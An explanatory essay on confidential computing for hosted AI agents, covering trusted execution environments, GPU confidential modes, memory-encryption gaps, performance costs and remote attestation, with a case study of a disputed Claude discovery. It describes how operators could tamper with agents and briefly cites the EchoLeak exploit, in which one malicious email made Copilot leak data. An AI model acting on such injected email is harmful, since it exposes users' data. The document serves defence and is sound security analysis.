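# Removing the platform operator from the trust base of AI agent systems

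## The operator's place in the trust base, and the argument for removing it

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for protecting data while a processor is working on it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a program needs its data in readable form, and whoever controls the machine can normally read it then too. The problem has grown with AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that carry out tasks in many steps, call outside tools such as a mail server or a search engine, and keep a memory between tasks. Agents often run on someone else's servers. Confidential computing is meant to remove the user's need to trust the people who run those servers, and to let her check this remotely before she hands anything over.

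The trusted computing base, or trust base, is everything that must work and behave honestly for a security promise to hold. A component belongs to it because its failure would break the promise, even if nobody has examined the component or has any reason to trust it. The operator is the party that runs the agent platform's servers, including its staff and anyone who has taken over its systems. On an ordinary server, the operator is in the trust base of every promise anyone makes about the agent.

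### What an operator can do on an ordinary server

Suppose a user asks a hosted agent to go through her mail each morning, pick out the invoices and file them with her other financial papers. The agent needs access to her files and her mail password or an equivalent token. Encryption protects the password and the files on the network and on disk, but the agent must have the password in memory as plain text to log in, and must have each invoice there to sort it. The agent most likely runs in a virtual machine. The hypervisor, the host program that creates virtual machines and normally controls all their memory, can read everything in that memory, including the password and the invoices.

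An administrator can copy the password and log in from somewhere else a month later. The administrator can also read the files and the conversation history, or replace the agent's code with a version that forwards each invoice to a third party. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, adds that a compromised operator can silently alter what a tool returns to the agent. In the example, the agent would then file an invoice with somebody else's account number. An operator can also restore yesterday's copy of the agent's memory, leaving the agent with no record of this morning's instruction to stop.

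Software inside the virtual machine offers little protection against an adversary who controls the hypervisor. Input filters, output classifiers and tool sandboxes all run on top of the hypervisor, so the adversary can bypass them. That adversary could be a dishonest operator or someone who has stolen an administrator's account.

The user depends on several parties besides the operator. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) identifies five parties to a hosted agent. The cloud operator runs the machines and schedules the work. A model provider supplies the language model, and an agent developer adds prompts, control code and sometimes a small fine-tuned supplement to the model. Tool providers run the services that the agent calls. The user supplies the inputs, which are often confidential. The paper's example is a company's compliance application, in which one agent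 summarises sensitive employee data while another fetches supporting documents. Together, the agents rely on an outside company's model, the employer's own supplement to it, a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations, all hosted on or reached through a cloud that the employer does not run.

One company often fills several of these roles. Bodea and colleagues list Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Databricks and Cloudflare among the firms that now sell agents as a hosted service. Google, for example, runs the cloud, trains the model and owns the mail service that the agent is likely to call. Shutting the operator out of the agent's memory achieves little if the same company wrote the code running there and that code sends the data back out. A user also gains little from an agent that hides her mail from Google if Google already hosts that mail.

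### Promises kept by policy and promises kept by mechanism

An operator can promise not to look at a client's secrets, or it can arrange things so that it cannot look. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, treats this as the question now facing companies that buy AI services. A promise not to look rests on policy, such as a contract, a privacy notice, or internal rules about who may open which records. Companies usually back their policies with real technical controls, such as permissions and access logs, but they administer those controls themselves, can change them, and decide how much of them outsiders see. Here, a promise kept by mechanism is one that depends on a control the operator cannot switch off without the client being able to notice. The client is the person, device or program that decides whether to send secrets.

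A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows the limits of a promise kept by policy. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that agents running Claude had found an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system sits beside repeating DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a September article in The New York Times.

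According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

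CNN reported on the quarrel on 8 October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". But according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

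Nothing in this coverage contradicts Anthropic, and there are decent reasons to think that two groups could have arrived at the same place separately. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many in the field knew about these systems. An October interview with Mestre, Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, has him saying that most of the genomic data behind his own work came from public databases. The overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Still, Anthropic's answer concerns which employees can open which records and what went into a training run, and outsiders cannot check either. Whoever believes it believes it on the company's word. This is awkward for Anthropic as well, because if the statement is true the company has no easy way of proving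 it. (Mestre is in a similar position, since outsiders cannot yet compare his unpublished drafts with Anthropic's results.)

Other customers were having the same argument that month. Kerner reports that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem. Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data retention policy. The second case shows that an operator can change a policy after customers have come to depend on it.

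A mechanism could have partly spared Mestre the question by letting him check, before he uploaded a draft, that the code receiving it could not keep a copy or pass one on. This would not have shown him who saw the DNA repeats first. He also told Anadolu that Claude could reach parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions, and the check would not have covered those copies because they were on other companies' servers. He asked, among other things, for a clear separation between the data a model works on and the data it trains on, and for auditable control over which connected services an agent may reach. He also expects universities to turn to private systems and to open models on their own machines. Self-hosting removes the outside operator but requires buying and running the hardware.

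### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that the host cannot read or change the memory inside it. The host is the operator's machine and the software on it outside the protected area, including the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) places TEEs in a wider class of "trusted computers", systems that aim to guarantee that a correctly written program does what its author wrote, or that let someone verify afterwards that it did. A TEE aims to provide both integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with the computation, and confidentiality, meaning that nobody outside has seen it. Blockchains, also in this class, provide integrity but do not by themselves keep anything secret.

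An enclave is a TEE that protects one process or part of a program. Intel SGX is the standard example, and Forough and colleagues rank its boundary as the narrowest of the platforms they compare. In the mail example, a developer might put into the enclave only the few hundred lines of code that hold the password and log in to the mail server, so little code has to be correct for the password to stay secret. But the developer has to split the program in two, and everything outside the enclave, probably including the invoices, remains open to the host.

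A confidential VM is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both provide confidential VMs. They are the more natural choice for agents because an existing agent service can move into one with fairly little change. However, the operating system and every library in the machine then become part of the trust base. Language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to GPU memory and computation. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it.

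Remote attestation lets a distant client obtain and check evidence about a TEE before trusting it. As the TEE starts, the hardware or its trusted firmware takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the loaded code and settings. A hash is a short string of digits that, for practical purposes, no other input will produce. The platform then issues an attestation report containing the measurement and the platform's version, signed with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The client sends the mail password only if the measurement matches the one it expects. Without attestation, the client would have only the operator's word that there was a TEE at all. Allen and colleagues observe that organisations quite commonly claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another, and attestation addresses that suspicion.

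### Why not use cryptography alone?

Two purely cryptographic methods would not need trusted hardware. In fully homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts her data under a key she never shares, and the server computes directly on the encrypted values. If E(x) is the encryption of a number x, the server can compute E(a + b) and E(a × b) from E(a) and E(b) without learning a or b. In principle, any computation, including a language model's, can be built from additions and multiplications. This removes both the operator and the chip maker from the trust base for confidentiality.

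Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several servers. In the simplest version, the client splits a number x into two random-looking shares that add up to x and gives one to each server. Neither share alone reveals anything about x. The servers can add numbers without communicating, but each multiplication requires them to exchange messages, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces. The method also has a trust base, since servers that pool their shares can recover the data.

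Both are too slow at present. Forough and colleagues put the overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which they consider impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters. With that overhead, an answer that takes ten seconds on an ordinary server would take between about 17 minutes and 28 hours, and an agent may call its model dozens of times in one task. By contrast, Bodea and colleagues built an agent platform called Omega on AMD confidential VMs and Nvidia H100 GPUs, and report that it performs as well as unprotected deployments.

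Besides being slow, homomorphic encryption suits agents badly because an ordinary mail server requires a readable password, which a machine holding only the encrypted password cannot supply. Every login would have to go back through the user's own device, which largely defeats the purpose of a hosted agent. A third technique, verifiable computing, produces a mathematical proof that a machine ran a given program correctly. This addresses tampering, but the machine that constructs the proof normally sees the data.

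### The argument in seven premises

The case for confidential computing can be stated as an argument with seven premises. If all seven are true, a client can give a secret to an agent on somebody else's server and know that the operator can neither read the secret nor change what the agent does with it.

1. The hardware keeps the host's software out. If the hypervisor or the boot firmware can get into the TEE's memory, the mail password is no safer than on an ordinary server.

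2. The attestation report is a true account of what the hardware loaded. An operator who could forge a report, or obtain a genuine one for altered code, could put any program it liked behind it.

3. The client is connected to the TEE that the report describes. A perfectly genuine report does no good if the connection ends at a different machine and the password goes there.

4. The client can know what the attested code does. A measurement identifies a program without describing it. The client needs some way to get from the hash to source code that she, or someone she has reason to rely on, has read.

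5. The hardware withstands whoever holds it. The operator usually has the server in its own building and can open the case, so keeping out the operator's software is only half of keeping out the operator.

6. All that the agent depends on lies inside the boundary. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component does not automatically cover the others. An agent may run in a sound TEE and keep its long-term memory in an ordinary database, where the operator can read the invoices at leisure.

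7. The AI system inside behaves acceptably. In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which Forough and colleagues describe, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user. A TEE would have run the same assistant faithfully.

Published designs do not try to establish all of these. Omega's stated trust base consists of the confidential computing hardware and its own runtime. Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware functions correctly and that a component behaves according to its measurement once the platform has validated it. They exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through timing and similar traces. Such assumptions are normal and necessary in systems research, but they include some of what a user most needs to know when deciding whether to hand over a password.

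Removing the operator from the trust base takes away only its power to read and to tamper. The operator still supplies the electricity and the network, and can stop the agent at any time, so Omega's threat model excludes denial of service.

The chip maker stays in the trust base. Intel, AMD or Nvidia designs the isolation and vouches for the keys that authenticate a report, and none of the seven premises removes the need to trust it. For example, Kerner describes a confidential service from the AI company Cohere, which registers the expected hardware and software values with an Intel service so that Intel can confirm at start-up that the machine matches them. Trusting the chip maker instead of the operator is reasonable for many users, because the chip maker normally has no access to the server and would usually need help from someone who does to exploit a flaw it had introduced. But a design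 flaw or a leaked signing key affects every customer of that chip at once, while a dishonest administrator affects only one operator's customers. If the chip maker and the operator work together, the user has no protection from either.

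## How processors and GPUs shut out the host's software

Premise 1 is that hardware can keep the hypervisor away from the page of memory that holds the agent's mail password. (A page is a fixed-size block of memory, usually 4 kilobytes.) A cloud needs host software to allocate memory, reclaim it and decide when each virtual machine runs. TEE designs leave those jobs to the hypervisor but try to stop it from seeing or altering the contents of the memory it allocates.

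A malicious hypervisor could try to read the memory page that holds the agent's password, or to overwrite it, for instance with the address of a different mail server. It could instead edit the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical addresses. The agent's program would then fetch a different page when it looked for the password.

### A forbidden memory access on each platform

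In Intel SGX, the firmware reserves a region of physical memory for enclaves when the machine starts. For each page, the processor records which enclave owns it and the address assigned to it in that enclave. A hypervisor that reads such a page gets only ones, and the processor discards the hypervisor's writes. The host still manages the page tables, so the processor checks each address translation against its record while the enclave runs. If the host has swapped the mappings of two pages, the access fails.

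Intel TDX gives every encryption key a number and carries it in the top bits of the physical address, according to Intel's (2026) technical paper on memory protection. Confidential VMs have private key numbers, and the host uses shared ones. If the hypervisor puts the agent's private number into an address, the processor raises a page fault, an error that cancels the access, according to Intel's white paper on TDX. If the hypervisor uses its own number instead, the hardware checks an ownership bit, which is set for each small line of memory that belongs to a confidential VM, and returns a fixed pattern in place of the data.

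If the hypervisor overwrites the page, the write goes through but clears the ownership bit on each line it changes. The agent's next read of such a line fails the ownership check, which terminates the virtual machine. The hypervisor can therefore destroy the agent but cannot make it read a false server address.

Editing the page tables fails because TDX keeps a separate, secure set for a confidential VM's private memory. Only the TDX module can change these. The module is a program signed by Intel that runs in a special processor mode, in memory that no other software can reach. To give the VM another page, the hypervisor must call the module, which tracks the owner of every page and will not map one page into two VMs. The module also saves and wipes the processor's registers before it returns control to the hypervisor, so that the password is not left in them. The module is therefore part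 of the trust base, and like any software it can contain bugs.

AMD SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor manage the page tables but checks its mappings against a Reverse Map Table. This table has an entry for each page of physical memory, recording which virtual machine owns the page and at which address that machine expects it. If the hypervisor tries to write to the page with the password, the processor looks up the entry and raises a page fault. If the hypervisor has edited its page tables to substitute another page, the address no longer matches the entry, and the agent's access faults. The original design lets the hypervisor read a protected page, but it gets only encrypted data. AMD's more recent server processors can hide the encrypted data as well.

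A security co-processor, a small separate processor on the same chip with its own firmware, sets up the Reverse Map Table before any confidential VM starts. It also manages the encryption keys and fills in the table entries for each new VM's first pages. The hypervisor can then propose changes through a special instruction, but the hardware marks each newly assigned page as unconfirmed, and the operating system inside the VM has to accept the page before using it. To keep the VM secure, that operating system must never accept two pages for the same address. AMD's design needs no counterpart to the TDX module on the main processor, but it depends on the co-processor's firmware and on the VM's operating system accepting pages correctly.

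Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is closer to Intel's arrangement. It divides the machine into four "worlds", one of which holds the confidential VMs, called realms. The processor checks every access to physical memory against a table that assigns each block to a world. A small trusted monitor manages the realms' page tables on the hypervisor's behalf.

### Memory encryption and its missing freshness

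The access checks take place inside the processor, so they can't stop someone from removing a memory module and reading it elsewhere. Encryption is meant to cover that case. Under TDX, the processor generates a fresh key for each confidential VM and keeps it in an internal table that software cannot read. Data is unencrypted in the processor's caches, and the hardware encrypts it before it reaches memory.

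Intel uses a standard method called AES-XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. If P is the block, E is encryption under the virtual machine's key and ⊕ is the bitwise exclusive-or, the encrypted block C is

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here T, called the tweak, is a value the hardware computes from the block's physical address with a second key. Because T differs from one address to the next, the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

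Suppose one block records whether the user has told the agent to stop. It has one ciphertext for "carry on" and another for "stop". Anyone who can observe the memory can see the block change, and change back, without the key. Someone who can also write directly to the memory chips could save the "carry on" ciphertext, wait until the user stops the agent, and put the old block back. It would decrypt correctly, and the agent would resume. The encryption lacks freshness, the assurance that data is current and not a replayed copy.

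The first generation of SGX did have freshness. The hardware kept a counter for each line of enclave memory, raised it at every write, and included it in the check on that line. The chip couldn't hold that many counters, so they were stored in ordinary memory under a tree of further counters whose root stayed inside the processor. To verify a line, the processor had to work up the tree until it reached a counter it already held. If each node covers eight below it, the tree needs seven levels for a protected region of 128 megabytes, a typical size in early SGX, and twelve for a terabyte. Each level can require another memory read. The counters and checks also took up roughly a quarter of the early SGX region.

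That added too much overhead for servers that protect whole virtual machines with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so their designers gave up freshness. On newer Xeon servers, SGX itself runs on the same encryption engine as TDX and no longer has the counters either. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the hardware detects tampering by replay, but Intel's white paper says that "Intel TDX does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks." TDX does protect against replay by the host's software, because the hypervisor cannot write an old block into private memory without clearing the ownership bit.

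TDX has two integrity modes that detect altered memory differently. Logical integrity relies on the ownership bit alone. It stops host software from reading or replacing private data through ordinary accesses, which Intel says is all it is meant to do. Cryptographic integrity adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed checksum, to every line. The hardware computes it from the ciphertext, the tweak, the ownership bit and a secret key.

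The difference matters for an attack like Rowhammer, in which software accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker never addresses the victim's memory, so the ownership check doesn't catch the attack. In logical mode, the agent would keep working with the corrupted data. In cryptographic mode, a random change has about one chance in 270 million of passing a 28-bit MAC. (Intel's 2026 paper gives the length as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another.) However, the MAC contains no counter, so it doesn't detect an attacker who restores an old block together with its old MAC.

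Cryptographic integrity also makes memory somewhat less reliable, because the MACs take up spare bits it would otherwise use to correct errors. Only some Intel chips support cryptographic integrity.

### Extending the boundary to the GPU

A hosted agent's language model runs mostly on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. They connect to the processor over PCIe, a standard link that the host can monitor. A confidential VM treats every device as untrusted by default, so a GPU cannot read the VM's private memory. But the GPU needs the model's weights and the user's invoices unencrypted to run the model.

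Nvidia introduced a confidential mode in its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in Blackwell. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the virtual machine and the GPU exchange data in this mode. When the virtual machine starts, Nvidia's driver inside it performs a key exchange with the GPU's firmware, giving both a shared secret that an eavesdropper on the link cannot work out. The driver then encrypts data and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory. Results return to the virtual machine the same way.

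This channel's encryption ensures freshness, which main memory's encryption does not. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption (AES-GCM, with 256-bit keys). If the host resends an old message, decryption fails because the receiver's count has advanced. This adds little overhead because each channel needs only a pair of counters, whereas main memory would need one for every line.

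The GPU also has to block access from the host, which on an ordinary server can read the GPU's memory and control registers directly. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 by reading all 16 megabytes of its register space from the host. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the positions returned a non-zero value and most of the others returned an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and 1,042 positions (0.02%) still returned a non-zero value. Nvidia has not fully documented what these 1,042 positions are for, and the paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, asks it to do so.

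Before the virtual machine gives the GPU any work, it requests the GPU's own attestation report. Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU derives its signing key from that key and its firmware. The report holds 64 measurement records. A program in the virtual machine checks the signature, queries Nvidia to see whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's published values. The processor's report does not cover the GPU, so a client who sees only the processor's report relies on the code in the virtual machine to have made these checks.

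The link between the virtual machine and the GPU is not fully protected. Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and an H100. The contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but much of the bookkeeping data around them was not. A host could follow which commands were in progress, and might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. It could also learn something about the size of larger transfers from how long they took. None of these leaks exposes a prompt or an invoice. But the largest and most sensitive flows pass through Nvidia's CUDA software, which is closed-source, so the researchers could only reason about what it ought to protect. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

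Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this traffic, even in confidential mode, but Blackwell GPUs do. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the Hopper H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted, and the Blackwell B100 encrypts it. Nvidia's white paper confirms that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic but is less clear about the memory. The GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so tapping it is much harder than tapping an ordinary memory module.

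A newer standard may eventually make bounce buffers unnecessary. It lets a confidential VM admit a device into its trusted boundary, so the device can read private memory over an encrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this as an option for Blackwell with suitable processors, but Asad and Grunseid found in June 2026 that their hardware and drivers did not yet support it.

### Accelerators without a confidential mode

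Not every AI accelerator can do what Nvidia's GPUs do. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on design principles by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, compares two ways of including an accelerator. In one, called native support, the accelerator itself decrypts data, isolates it and issues a report. Ideally, only the accelerator would hold the key, and the processor would pass along data it could not read. With Nvidia's GPUs, the data is also readable in the confidential VM, so the client has to trust two TEEs. An agent needs the confidential VM anyway, because the code that logs in to the mail server runs on the processor.

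The alternative is to bridge an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the processor. The processor or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can reach the accelerator, but the data crosses to it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight" and mention side-channel attacks. Someone with a probe on the link could read the invoices. If the hypervisor enforces the restriction and the operator supplies the hypervisor, the operator is also back in the trust base. Bridging could still be worthwhile against a dishonest administrator who cannot alter the hypervisor or get near the machine.

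### What protection costs in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic on a GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found that the slowdown comes from crossing the encrypted boundaries. They ran the same models with and without protection on one server with Intel TDX and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without.

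Twelve extra microseconds per command add up because a model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can take many commands. When Asad and Grunseid served a small model on one GPU with the vLLM software, each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, a difference that corresponds to about 185 commands. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and launching it as a single unit. In a synthetic test, that cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

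The table gives the loss of throughput, meaning tokens produced per second, for several set-ups. SGLang, like vLLM, is software for serving models.

| Source | Hardware and model | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | Same | About 3% |
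| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, 32 requests at once | 14.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, SGLang as shipped | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300s, Qwen3.5-397B, SGLang | 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

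The loss of more than a third is a software problem. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next, but confidential mode forced it to wait for the copy to finish. A patch moves the copying so that it no longer delays the next token. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a slowdown that software cannot remove.

Nvidia's figures come from its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, where the headline figure is 98% of unprotected performance. The text qualifies this as "up to" 98%, and several of the measured losses are above 5%. Both sources have an interest in the technology, but they roughly agree and publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests. At a 3% loss, a ten-second answer would take about 10.3 seconds.

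Agents may do somewhat worse than the best rows. An agent that reads a long email and replies with a short instruction to file an invoice produces few tokens for each one it takes in, much like the workload with the 14% loss. In that workload, the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data to process the input and then produce little output over which to spread the overhead. Asad and Grunseid also found that dividing the model differently among the GPUs can help a great deal. With 32,000 tokens in and 256 out, one arrangement lost 14.5%, and another, with a different model, lost 1.9%. They did not measure how long attestation and starting a confidential VM take.

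### What the vendors exclude

None of these designs guarantees that the agent will keep running. Intel states in its white paper that protecting a confidential VM against denial of service by the hypervisor is "not a security objective of Intel TDX". Nertney and Mandakolathur list "Denial of service attacks" as out of scope for Nvidia's GPUs, and AMD also excludes them for SEV-SNP. These exclusions follow from leaving the hypervisor in charge of memory and scheduling.

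The host also carries all the agent's network and disk traffic. Encryption hides the contents, but the operator can still see, for example, that the agent contacts a certain mail server at eight each morning and roughly how much it downloads. Vendors do not promise to hide these patterns.

Side channels are a related gap. A program can leak secrets through its timing, the pages it touches, or what it leaves in a shared cache. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes several of these channels. Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing, but other channels remain. Google's security review of version 1.5 of the TDX module excluded attacks that reveal memory access patterns, "Despite the known risk", so even a clean result would have been little evidence that the module resists them.

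Vendors promise only partial protection against physical attacks. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists "Simple physical attack protection" among TDX's objectives and gives probing memory and swapping memory modules as examples of such attacks. AMD promises protection against an attacker who removes the memory and analyses it later, but not against one who alters it while the machine is running. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "Basic physical attacks" as in scope and "Sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

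The line between basic and sophisticated physical attacks is hard to place. Nvidia states as a goal that interposers, small circuits placed on a connection to observe or alter its traffic, "cannot leak data or code" from PCIe or from the server's main memory. Nvidia can enforce this on the PCIe link, where it controls the encryption, but the Intel or AMD processor encrypts main memory. Equal data there can produce equal ciphertext, and an interposer can expose this pattern. Intel's own threat model does not include protection against an interposer that replays old blocks.

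## What an attestation report says and what it leaves out

A TEE protects whatever program the host loads into it, even an agent that forwards every invoice to a third party. Premise 2 is that the attestation report the client receives accurately describes what the hardware loaded.

### From launch to signature

AMD publishes the full format of its SEV-SNP report, which makes it a convenient example. To start a confidential VM, the hypervisor hands memory pages to the security co-processor, which encrypts each one and adds it to a running hash. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, part of the documentation for a product called Contrast, gives the rule as

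L ← H(L ‖ page ‖ metadata)

Here L is the hash so far, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and the metadata includes the page's address in the VM. When the hypervisor signals that the launch is finished, L becomes the VM's 384-bit measurement.

Some files can be checked without being measured page by page. A measured page can hold a larger file's hash, and a measured boot program can block the file from starting if its hash doesn't match. The measurement in Contrast covers the operating system's kernel, initial file system and start-up options.

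The client then sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number. Software in the VM hashes the nonce together with the VM's public key and sends the hash to the co-processor with a request for a report. The hypervisor carries this request but cannot read it, and any change would be detected, because the co-processor gave the VM secret keys for these messages at launch.

The nonce shows that the report is new. A signed timestamp would be simpler, but *RFC 9334*, an IETF document on remote attestation, notes that many TEEs have no clock of their own. Those TEEs would have to get the time from the host, and the operator could set it to any value.

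Finally, the co-processor fills in the report and signs it. It derives the signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware and microcode. AMD signs a certificate for that key with an intermediate key, and signs the intermediate key with its root key. The client's software already contains the root certificate. If every signature in the chain is valid, the report was signed with a key that belongs to a genuine AMD chip.

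### The fields of a report

AMD's firmware specification (revision 1.57, January 2025) defines a 1,184-byte report. The signature covers the first 672 bytes. The table lists the fields that matter most to a client.

| Field | Content | What a client can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | The hash of the pages loaded at launch | Compare it with the value she expects |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes supplied by software in the VM | Find her own nonce and the VM's public key, in hashed form |
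| POLICY | Limits on how the host may run the VM | Check that the host may not debug it |
| REPORTED_TCB | The firmware and microcode versions behind the signing key | Reject versions with known flaws |
| LAUNCH_TCB | The versions in place when the VM started | Notice a VM that started on older firmware |
| CHIP_ID | The chip's unique identifier, which the host can hide | Recognise a particular processor |
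| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes supplied by the hypervisor at launch | Check the hash of a configuration file |
| PLATFORM_INFO | Hardware settings, such as whether the processor hides encrypted memory from the host | Reject a setting she considers unsafe |
| REPORT_ID | A number that stays the same for the VM's lifetime | Tell whether the same VM is answering again |

A verifier needs to check the report's POLICY field as well as its measurement. The firmware has a command that decrypts a VM's memory for debugging, and the policy determines whether the host may use it. The operator could start exactly the right code under a policy that allows debugging, then read the mail password out of memory. The measurement would still match, because it doesn't include the policy.

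The signature also means different things for different fields. The co-processor calculates MEASUREMENT itself, but it copies REPORT_DATA from the VM and HOST_DATA from the hypervisor without interpreting either. For those two fields, the signature shows only that the VM or hypervisor supplied the data, and the client has to decide whether to believe it.

### Releasing a mail credential

Suppose the user keeps her mail token in a key service, a program that stores secrets and hands them to TEEs that pass its checks. It runs on a machine outside the operator's control. The agent's VM starts without the token and asks for it. The service sends a nonce, receives a report, and makes these checks:

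1. The signatures lead from the report to AMD's root key.
2. REPORT_DATA matches the hash of the nonce and the public key the VM has presented.
3. The policy forbids debugging.
4. The measurement is on the service's list of accepted values.
5. The patch level, meaning the firmware and microcode versions, is at or above the service's minimum, both in the report and in AMD's certificate.

If all five checks succeed, the service encrypts the token with the VM's public key and sends it. Only the VM has the matching private key, so the operator can carry the message but can't read it. If any check fails, the service sends nothing.

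The IETF's document separates two roles that the key service combines here. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. A company with thousands of VMs might use one verifier for all of them. Each application then has to recognise only the verifier's signature, but the verifier becomes part of the trust base.

The IETF warns that an attacker who can change the reference values (the list of accepted measurements), or the policy for applying them, compromises the whole attestation process. If the operator ran the key service, it could add the hash of its own program to the list and collect the token, so the user would again be relying on the operator's promise.

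### Changing one byte

If the operator changed one letter of the mail server's address in the agent's code, the altered agent would log in to a server the operator owns and send it the token.

The change alters one measured page, or a file hash stored in a measured page. From that page on, every value of L is different, and so is the final measurement. About half of its 384 bits change, as they would if the operator had replaced the whole program. If the operator left the old file hash in the measured page, the boot program would reject the altered file.

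The altered VM can still start. SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor supply an expected measurement at launch, and the co-processor aborts if the actual measurement differs, but a dishonest operator can omit the expected measurement or supply the altered VM's. The co-processor then signs a genuine report containing the new measurement. The key service doesn't find that measurement on its list, so it withholds the token. The altered agent can run for as long as the operator likes, but it can't access the user's mailbox.

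The operator could send an old report from the unaltered agent, but that report would contain the wrong nonce. Writing the old measurement into the new report would invalidate the signature. The operator could then only change the byte after launch, once the co-processor has finished measuring, which the hardware's access checks are meant to prevent.

A legitimate update has the same effect. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the agent, the measurement changes just as completely, and the service refuses the token until someone adds the new value. The hash doesn't show whether a change is a bug fix or a back door, so somebody has to review each release and decide whether to add its value. An agent developer may publish several releases a week.

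### What a matching report leaves open

When the service releases the token, it has verified that a genuine AMD chip, at an acceptable patch level, loaded code with the expected measurement, but not that the code is correct. If the part that reads invoices has a bug, every copy of the code has the same bug and the same measurement.

The measurement also does not cover what the agent reads after it starts, so a malicious email like the one in the EchoLeak exploit would not change the measurement.

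The report can also go out of date quickly. The IETF's document notes that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, and that a freshness check only shortens the time in which this can happen. On SEV-SNP, the nonce proves that the co-processor signed the report after the verifier issued the nonce, but the co-processor calculated the measurement at launch, which may have been weeks earlier.

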